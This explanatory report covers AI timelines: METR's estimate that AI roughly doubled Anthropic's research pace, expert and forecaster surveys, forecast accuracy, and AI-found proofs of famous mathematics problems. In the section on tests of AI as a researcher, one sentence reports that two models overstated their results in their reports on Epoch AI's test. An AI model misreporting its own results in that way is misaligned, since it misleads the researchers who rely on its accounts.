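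Anthropic's own statements had moved in the same direction. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In a private version of Anthropic's report, the central estimate of the speedup was just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from those private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

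### From twice as fast to 1.7

Forecasters needed to know how much of the acceleration AI had caused. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7. This follows from METR's numbers if separate causes multiply. AI's 80% share of a doubling is then 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15, since 1.74 × 1.15 = 2. Taking 80% of the extra speed on the benchmark index gives almost the same answer, 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

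The result is only as accurate as the estimates of the total acceleration and of AI's share of it. If the true acceleration were a factor of 1.3, AI's part would be about 1.2, and if it were a factor of 3, AI's part would be about 2.4. If AI caused half of a doubling instead of 80% of it, its part would be about 1.4.

A speed-up of 1.7 or 2 in overall progress requires a much larger one in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, works out how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If software normally accounts for half to two-thirds of progress, and compute grows no faster than before, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3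 to allow for uncertainty.

Better software in turn comes from both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally (*a* = 0.5), doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace for several months takes still more labour. Cotra arrives at an uplift of perhaps tenfold, which she describes as if everyone at Anthropic could live through ten days for each day outside.

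This is very close to the employees' own estimate. In informal Slack polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement is only limited support for Cotra's answer, which changes a great deal with the inputs. If AI's part of the acceleration were only 1.4, the first two steps would give an uplift of about three.

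### The November forecast

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published their largest revision. They forecast a new milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now expected SAR in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

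| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The last change is larger than it looks, because research involves more than programming, which makes a SAR a higher standard than an Automated Coder. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues called the METR assessment the biggest reason for the change. They calculated that, with a speed-up of 1.7, real progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure, although in August they had judged that events overall were moving only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

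One method assumes that "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, keeps improving at its recent rate, which gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the trend in employees' reports of their own uplift from AI gives mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's full model gives February 2027 when limited to simulated futures with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later, because it implied slower growth between May and November.

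The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most of them rely on data from Anthropic, so a mistake about how much AI is helping the company would move several dates at once. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the full model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. When an event happens despite such a low predicted probability, the model may be wrong in ways that discarding some of its simulations cannot fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly and warned that there could be errors.

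Other people had been even further from METR's figure. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's figure, and thought that those who were surprised had paid too little attention to what AI company employees had been saying.

### Short timelines without an explosion

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 would complete the loop in which AI improves AI, but progress could then either speed up or fade. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, writes that METR's assessment made him expect full automation of AI research much sooner but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion.

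Davidson divides the loop into three stages. In the first, better AI provides more research labour. This effect looks much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in benchmark scores came with a large rise in the labour AI provides. The simplified equation assumes that labour grows only as fast as software. If labour grows faster, the loop can accelerate even when *a* is somewhat smaller than *d*.

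In the second stage, extra labour has to produce results without a matching increase in compute. Some economists had argued that a shortage of compute would prevent even a modest speed-up. A doubling of the pace at Anthropic is strong evidence against that, but weak evidence about what would happen at five or ten times the old pace. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models than anyone has trained, in which case no amount of labour could replace the missing compute. METR told readers it saw no bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that judgement.

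The third stage is how much better AI gets for a given amount of research. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the recent acceleration needs another explanation, such as reinforcement learning making progress easier. That would mean research pays off better than people thought, which also strengthens the loop. A sceptic can avoid both conclusions only by arguing that the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks, which is still possible because alternative estimates go as low as 1.1.

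### Tests of AI as a researcher

METR measured a company in which people and AI work together. In other tests, AI does research alone, and it has done poorly in some of them.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results do not show whether they could have invented it.

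In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions on which human researchers had unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are a very small sample, and plenty of human research is rejected too, but a lack of programming ability was evidently not why the agents failed.

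*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) points the other way. On its eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designs experiments and draws conclusions, but the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming them. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and on this trend they would have matched the best experts around mid-2026.

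If that result applies to real research, it matters for the equation, because a researcher who needs fewer experiments is less limited by compute. But the task and a way to measure success were already given, which makes choosing the next experiment easier than when researchers must also decide what to achieve. The experts Jaffe and Sherburn recruited may also be weaker than the best researchers at a leading AI company.

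Anthropic's own figures are the most impressive, but they measure something different, the amount of code produced. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Infobae, reporting on a securities filing in October, later put the figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level, with Claude writing over 90% of the company's code in September.

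Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another internal test, each new model tries to make the same training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast eleven months later. AI companies pay people to do this kind of work, but it is ideal for AI because timing the code immediately shows whether a change helped.

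Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would pass half in February 2027 and reach 100% a year later. However, the estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading work under supervision does not show that Claude could do it unsupervised.

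### Why all the results can be true

The tests measure different parts of research, which involves choosing a question, thinking of a method, writing the code, running the experiment, and judging whether the result means anything. Anthropic's code figures are about writing the code. *TasteVal* is about choosing experiments once the question is fixed. Epoch AI tested whether models could think of the method, and Kirgis and colleagues tested the whole process, including whether experts would accept the result. METR's figure of two covers everything that Anthropic's people and models achieve together, so it can be high even if the models would fail without the people.

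Much of the difference seems to come from how easily the work can be checked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. It estimates that on ordinary tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon is half to a third as long as on METR's. These estimates imply a 40- to 60-fold gap between kinds of work that the same employee might do in one week. New training methods and research papers are much harder to check than faster code.

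A very large speedup in one part of a project can produce only a moderate speedup overall. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which people spend six writing and fixing code, two waiting for training runs, and two deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the programming 12 times as fast, those six weeks shrink to half a week and the whole project takes 4.5 weeks, which is 2.2 times as fast as before. Employees who mostly program could honestly report a 12-fold speedup while the company's progress only about doubled.

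This explanation and Cotra's both connect an uplift of about ten with a doubling, but they lead to different expectations. In Cotra's calculation, AI speeds up all of the researchers' work, and another tenfold rise in uplift would roughly triple the pace of software improvement, at least at first. In the invented project, the speed-up has nearly reached its limit. Even if programming took no time, the project would still take four weeks, so it could run at most 2.5 times as fast as it used to until AI shortened the other parts.

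*TasteVal* suggests that AI is already starting to shorten one of them. METR's interviews give weaker support, since staff described "signs of life" of models doing important parts of model training alone, but not yet to great effect. Models' failures in the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues are evidence that the hardest parts still need people. But those tests used older models than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October. Abilities are doubling every few months on some measures, so a result from July may already be out of date.

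A SAR has to be good at every part of research, including the parts that are hard to check, so a faster-rising benchmark index cannot show how close we are to one. A test like Epoch AI's comes closer to showing this, as long as the models have not already read about the answer. A model inventing an equally good training method without help in early 2027 would be better evidence for the AI Futures Project's new date than another doubling in the amount of code.

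## What researchers and forecasters expect, and how their forecasts have scored

The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 come from a few people who study AI timelines for a living. Larger groups of AI researchers and skilled forecasters have mostly given dates in the 2040s or later. Some of this gap comes from the wording of the questions and some from who answers them. The rest is disagreement about whether fast progress on benchmarks means AGI is close.

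### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it listed everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). After a trial with paid and unpaid groups, it offered everyone $50 to take part. In all, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

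The survey used two formats to ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of those who got the question said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

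The 2022 survey put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2060, and the 2023 survey put it 13 years earlier, at 2047. Between 2016 and 2022 the date had moved by only one year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But for the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved by only one year on average. The jump in the HLMI date therefore looks more like a change in researchers' general outlook than the sum of what they had learned about separate skills.

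The question's format changed the forecasts more than that year of progress did. People asked to name a year for each probability put the 50% mark 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues gave both equal weight.

An average can also hide how far people disagree. If half of a group were certain of HLMI by 2040 and the other half were certain it would not come this century, the average would be 50% for every year from 2040 to 2100, which nobody in the group believes. Real opinion is less divided but still varies very widely. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the answers about tasks with those about jobs and estimated that the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to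 60%.

Most researchers who expect HLMI do not think it would bring explosive progress at once. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

AI Impacts asked a different 774 people when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, almost seventy years after the 50% date for every task. Nobody got both questions, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and something about the questions must have produced most of the gap.

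In the raw answers, too, the median respondent gave a higher chance for all tasks within twenty years (30%) than for all occupations (2%).

Grace and colleagues suggest several causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although the question told them not to. The people asked about occupations had also just estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. That last difference seems the most likely to have a large effect, because somebody who has just pictured a surgeon at work has a specific difficulty in mind, whereas "every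 task" is abstract.

Forecasters can also misjudge which jobs will be hardest to automate. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical work as among the last to be automated, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and health care with 56, but AI went on to improve fastest in programming and mathematics.

Adamczewski combines the two questions into one forecast, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Averaging the two answers, which differ because of the questions' wording, stops people from choosing the one they prefer, though it doesn't show which is right. Adamczewski found that reports of the survey quoted the earlier date for tasks far more often than the later one.

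### The 2024 survey and a question about scaling

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers and published the results in September 2026. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The 2023 survey's forecast was about 2050, so researchers had not become more optimistic about this after another year of rapid progress.

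A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, asked about methods instead of dates, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. Someone can believe this and still expect AGI soon, although critics of AGI optimism often quote the result as if it meant that 76% of researchers think AGI is far away. For example, a researcher might give scaling a 30% chance of producing AGI by 2035 and, if it fails, give some new method a 40% chance of succeeding by then. That researcher would be among the 76%, yet would put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%.

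The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. A respondent who took it to mean larger models trained on more text could have been right to call them insufficient, even if adding reinforcement learning turns out to be enough. The AAAI result is good evidence that most respondents expected something more to be necessary, but it provides very little evidence about how long that would take to find.

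### The LEAP panel

The most recent large survey on when AGI will arrive is the eighth wave of the LEAP panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

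"AGI by 2050" is therefore a slightly optimistic summary. Multiplying by the 80% puts the experts' estimated probability of AGI at roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

The panel forecast AGI indirectly, by predicting whether more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. This avoids the need for a test that everybody accepts, but it adds a second uncertainty. Panelists might keep disagreeing for years after a system met the definition, or they might agree too early because a system impressed them.

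An earlier LEAP question had a worse problem. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress, which the institute reported as a 23% chance that it would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post, objects that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Its example is a question about what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer about 100%, since nearly all volcanologists will agree on whether it happened. One of the report's authors defended the format, partly because it lets the institute reward accurate answers, but the institute corrected its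 wording in December 2025. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem by asking for a probability.

The post also argues that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since in it AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Offering only three scenarios, all with a good deal of progress, may have shifted answers towards faster progress. The report's author replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

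The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon help to explain its late dates for AGI. When the survey opened, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, eight months later, which matches METR's long-run trend of doubling about every seven months. But the median expert expected eight hours only in 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so the two forecasts together imply that the doubling time would lengthen to almost three years. These medians come from separate questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, the experts seem to have expected an abrupt slowdown after 2026, and the survey summary gives no reason for it. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

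Panelists have come to expect a larger impact from AI. LEAP asks them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered twice, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts now give a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10. They give only a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so some of them apparently think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

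### What company leaders say

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates. Amodei, for example, says 2027 or 2028, and Hassabis says two to three years from October 2026. Hassabis said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer" (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*).

Some employees of AI companies also think a great deal could happen soon. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed by July, says those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, ask the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. People who only wanted to raise the value of their shares would be unlikely to ask for this, so the request makes it more likely that the signatories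 mean what they say.

Independent forecasters have moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, according to Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
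|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | Every occupation automatable | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | HLMI | Half expected it by 2030 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI (LEAP definition) | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI (LEAP definition) | 2047, if before 2100 |
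| Amodei | June 2026 | Powerful AI | 2027 or 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

Definitions alone cannot explain the differences between these forecasts. HLMI includes physical work and is stricter than LEAP's definition of AGI, yet the AI Digest respondents expected HLMI two decades before LEAP's experts expected AGI. The AI Impacts survey used almost the same definition as AI Digest's, but its respondents' date was 17 years later. These two surveys were little more than a year apart, so much of the difference between them must come from who took part.

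### Who enters the field, who answers and who gets quoted

People who think AGI is near have a stronger reason to work on it. Imagine 1,000 young computer scientists, 100 of whom expect AGI within ten years. If half of those 100 join companies trying to build it, but only 5% of the other 900 do, the companies hire 50 believers and 45 others. A view that 10% of the group holds becomes the majority view inside the companies because of who chose to join, not because anyone learned something new.

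Selection of this kind makes employees' beliefs weaker evidence, but they are still evidence. Employees also use models months before the public does, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that those models gave them information the public lacked. Selection also cannot easily explain why the same people have moved their forecasts earlier. Hassabis, for example, was leading an AI company both in June and in October, when he gave an earlier date.

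The AI Digest recruited through posts on X and its own newsletter, so most of its respondents already followed AI forecasting. AI Impacts partly avoided this problem by writing to everyone who had published at the chosen venues, but only 15% of the people it reached replied. If a third of the field expected HLMI within twenty years and were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up half of the sample.

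AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that a large bias is unlikely. Large surveys of specialists often get low response rates, and a similar survey of AI researchers got only 4%. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. These points are a good answer to the main criticism AI Impacts addresses, that worried researchers inflated the survey's estimates of extinction risk. They are a weaker defense of the survey's dates, because the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", which may well appeal more to people who expect a lot of progress.

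The biases that AI Impacts could measure are fairly small, and not all of them make the forecast date earlier. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and they expected HLMI 11 years sooner than other respondents, so the forecast date would have been earlier if more of them had responded. Authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

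Journalists and campaigners then select again, and not only when they quote 2047 and leave out 2116. A forecast of AGI next year makes a headline, while "probably some time in the second half of the century" does not. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five of its eleven, and four had failed:

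- Geoffrey Hinton's, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025

The prediction that came true was of an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These five predictions were chosen because they were prominent, so they can't show how accurate AI forecasts are in general, but they are a reason to be cautious about the forecasts people are most likely to hear.

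### How the forecasts have scored

Less publicized forecasts have more often predicted too little progress than too much. Todd compared various groups' predictions with 18 months of actual events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey covers only 2025.

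| Quantity | Forecast by | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
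| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd underestimated progress on FrontierMath even though he was more optimistic than most. He gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A move from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it doubles the number of problems solved, and two more doublings would bring the score to about 16%. Adding two percentage points each time would bring it to only 8%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

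Claude Mythos Preview almost reached the LEAP experts' year-end forecast for time horizons before their survey had closed.

The largest error was in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date in the 2024 survey, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted such progress. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

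AI researchers have not always been too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey with progress up to ChatGPT's release, and judged that the experts had got the overall pace "just right". By 2023, researchers had moved their dates later for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, so they seem to have become more cautious shortly before progress sped up.

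AI companies' revenue has exceeded even some enthusiasts' forecasts. The AI Digest respondents expected much faster progress than most people did, but they forecast only about half of the companies' actual revenue for 2025. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

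Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most had expected.

Todd and AI Forecast Ledger seem to judge company leaders differently mostly because they apply different standards. The ledger counts a prediction as wrong if it hasn't come true by its deadline. Todd measures how late it was, and finds that things leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction about code is an example, since Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's own code by September 2026. If the same ratio held over longer periods, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or late 2028 to 2035, but nobody has tested whether it does. Leaders' predictions about next year's models are based on work their companies have already begun, which is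 not true of predictions about 2029.

### Whether good benchmark forecasts show who is right about AGI

Accurate forecasts over 18 months help to choose between two views of AGI only if the views predicted different things for that period, and often they did not. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree on a crucial point, which is how much benchmark scores indicate about progress towards AGI. If both expect the scores to rise quickly, another year of rising scores does not help settle their disagreement.

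The AI Digest results fit this. People who expected HLMI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest, and were slightly less accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance. But 90% of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so this mostly compared people who thought it was about five years away with people who thought it was about fifteen. It didn't test the accuracy of people who expect HLMI much later, such as in 2070.

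Todd's comparison covers a wider range of opinion, and in it people who expected AGI later did tend to underestimate progress more. This is evidence for earlier dates, but its strength depends on whether the errors were independent. For example, someone might start with a 30% chance that AGI is near, and think the fast trend was 80% likely to continue if AGI is near and 40% likely if it is not. The continued trend should raise their estimate to 46%. If they then saw five benchmarks beat the forecasts and counted each as independent evidence of that same strength, their estimate would rise to 93%. But the five results would have had largely the same cause, so most of the increase would come from counting it five times.

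Progress in mathematics should count for more than a gain on another benchmark, because AI has already produced new mathematical ideas. Many people had expected these to come late, perhaps after machines could do most other work, and some sceptics had cited their absence as a reason to doubt that language models could lead to AGI. However, mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof.

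Forecasts about work would be a better test, since people with early and late dates disagree about how AI will eventually affect jobs. Their forecasts for work have also mostly agreed so far, because hardly anyone expected many jobs to disappear by 2026. Revenue comes closest to measuring usefulness, and it has grown faster than either group predicted. But companies can spend $100 billion a year on AI that helps their employees without being able to replace many of them. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 and the LEAP experts' date of 2050 imply very different numbers of programmers and accountants that companies will still need in 2030, and forecasters could estimate those numbers now.

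## Mathematics, everyday work and the argument that change will be slow

AI has improved faster in mathematics than almost anywhere else. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Most paid work has changed much less. Optimists expect AI to make similar progress elsewhere soon, while sceptics think mathematics is a special case because a computer can check a proof but not a legal strategy or a lesson plan. Others expect AI to become very capable but still take decades to change the economy.

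### Three famous problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven "Millennium" problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how that could happen. If a speed *v* starts at 1 and always grows at the rate *v*², then *v* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. In a fluid, viscosity counteracts such growth, but for roughly 90 years nobody could show whether it always prevents the speed from becoming infinite.

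On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes a group of 10,000 agents running on a model that the public cannot use. According to OpenAI's account, quoted at length in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which would cost about $6.5 million at Astra's public prices.

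In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of half of another Millennium problem. It shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The other half, whether the theory has a "mass gap" (a lightest particle with a mass above zero), was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), five outside experts accepted the proof but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

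The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The zeta function adds up 1/*n*^*s* over all positive whole numbers *n*, and mathematicians extend it to complex values of *s*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, every zero of this function has a real part of exactly ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing.

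With the hypothesis proved, mathematicians know how accurate their standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is. The estimate is the integral of 1/ln *t* up to *x*, and its error is less than √*x* × ln *x* / 8π for any *x* above 2,657. For a trillion, the estimate is within about 1.1 million of the true count of 37.6 billion. The same bound holds for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

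Armstrong and Sotala had used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something that needs an unpredictable new insight. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What a computer check establishes

Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent programs confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof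 checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists 175,187 modules, all of which compile, and reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Comparing statements matters because a valid proof can still prove the wrong thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A misstatement could also make a famous problem trivially easy. For some theorems, even the statement is hard to check. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

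Many other AI proofs have had less scrutiny than Alpöge's. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Three papers without Lean code had a sign error and have since been retracted.

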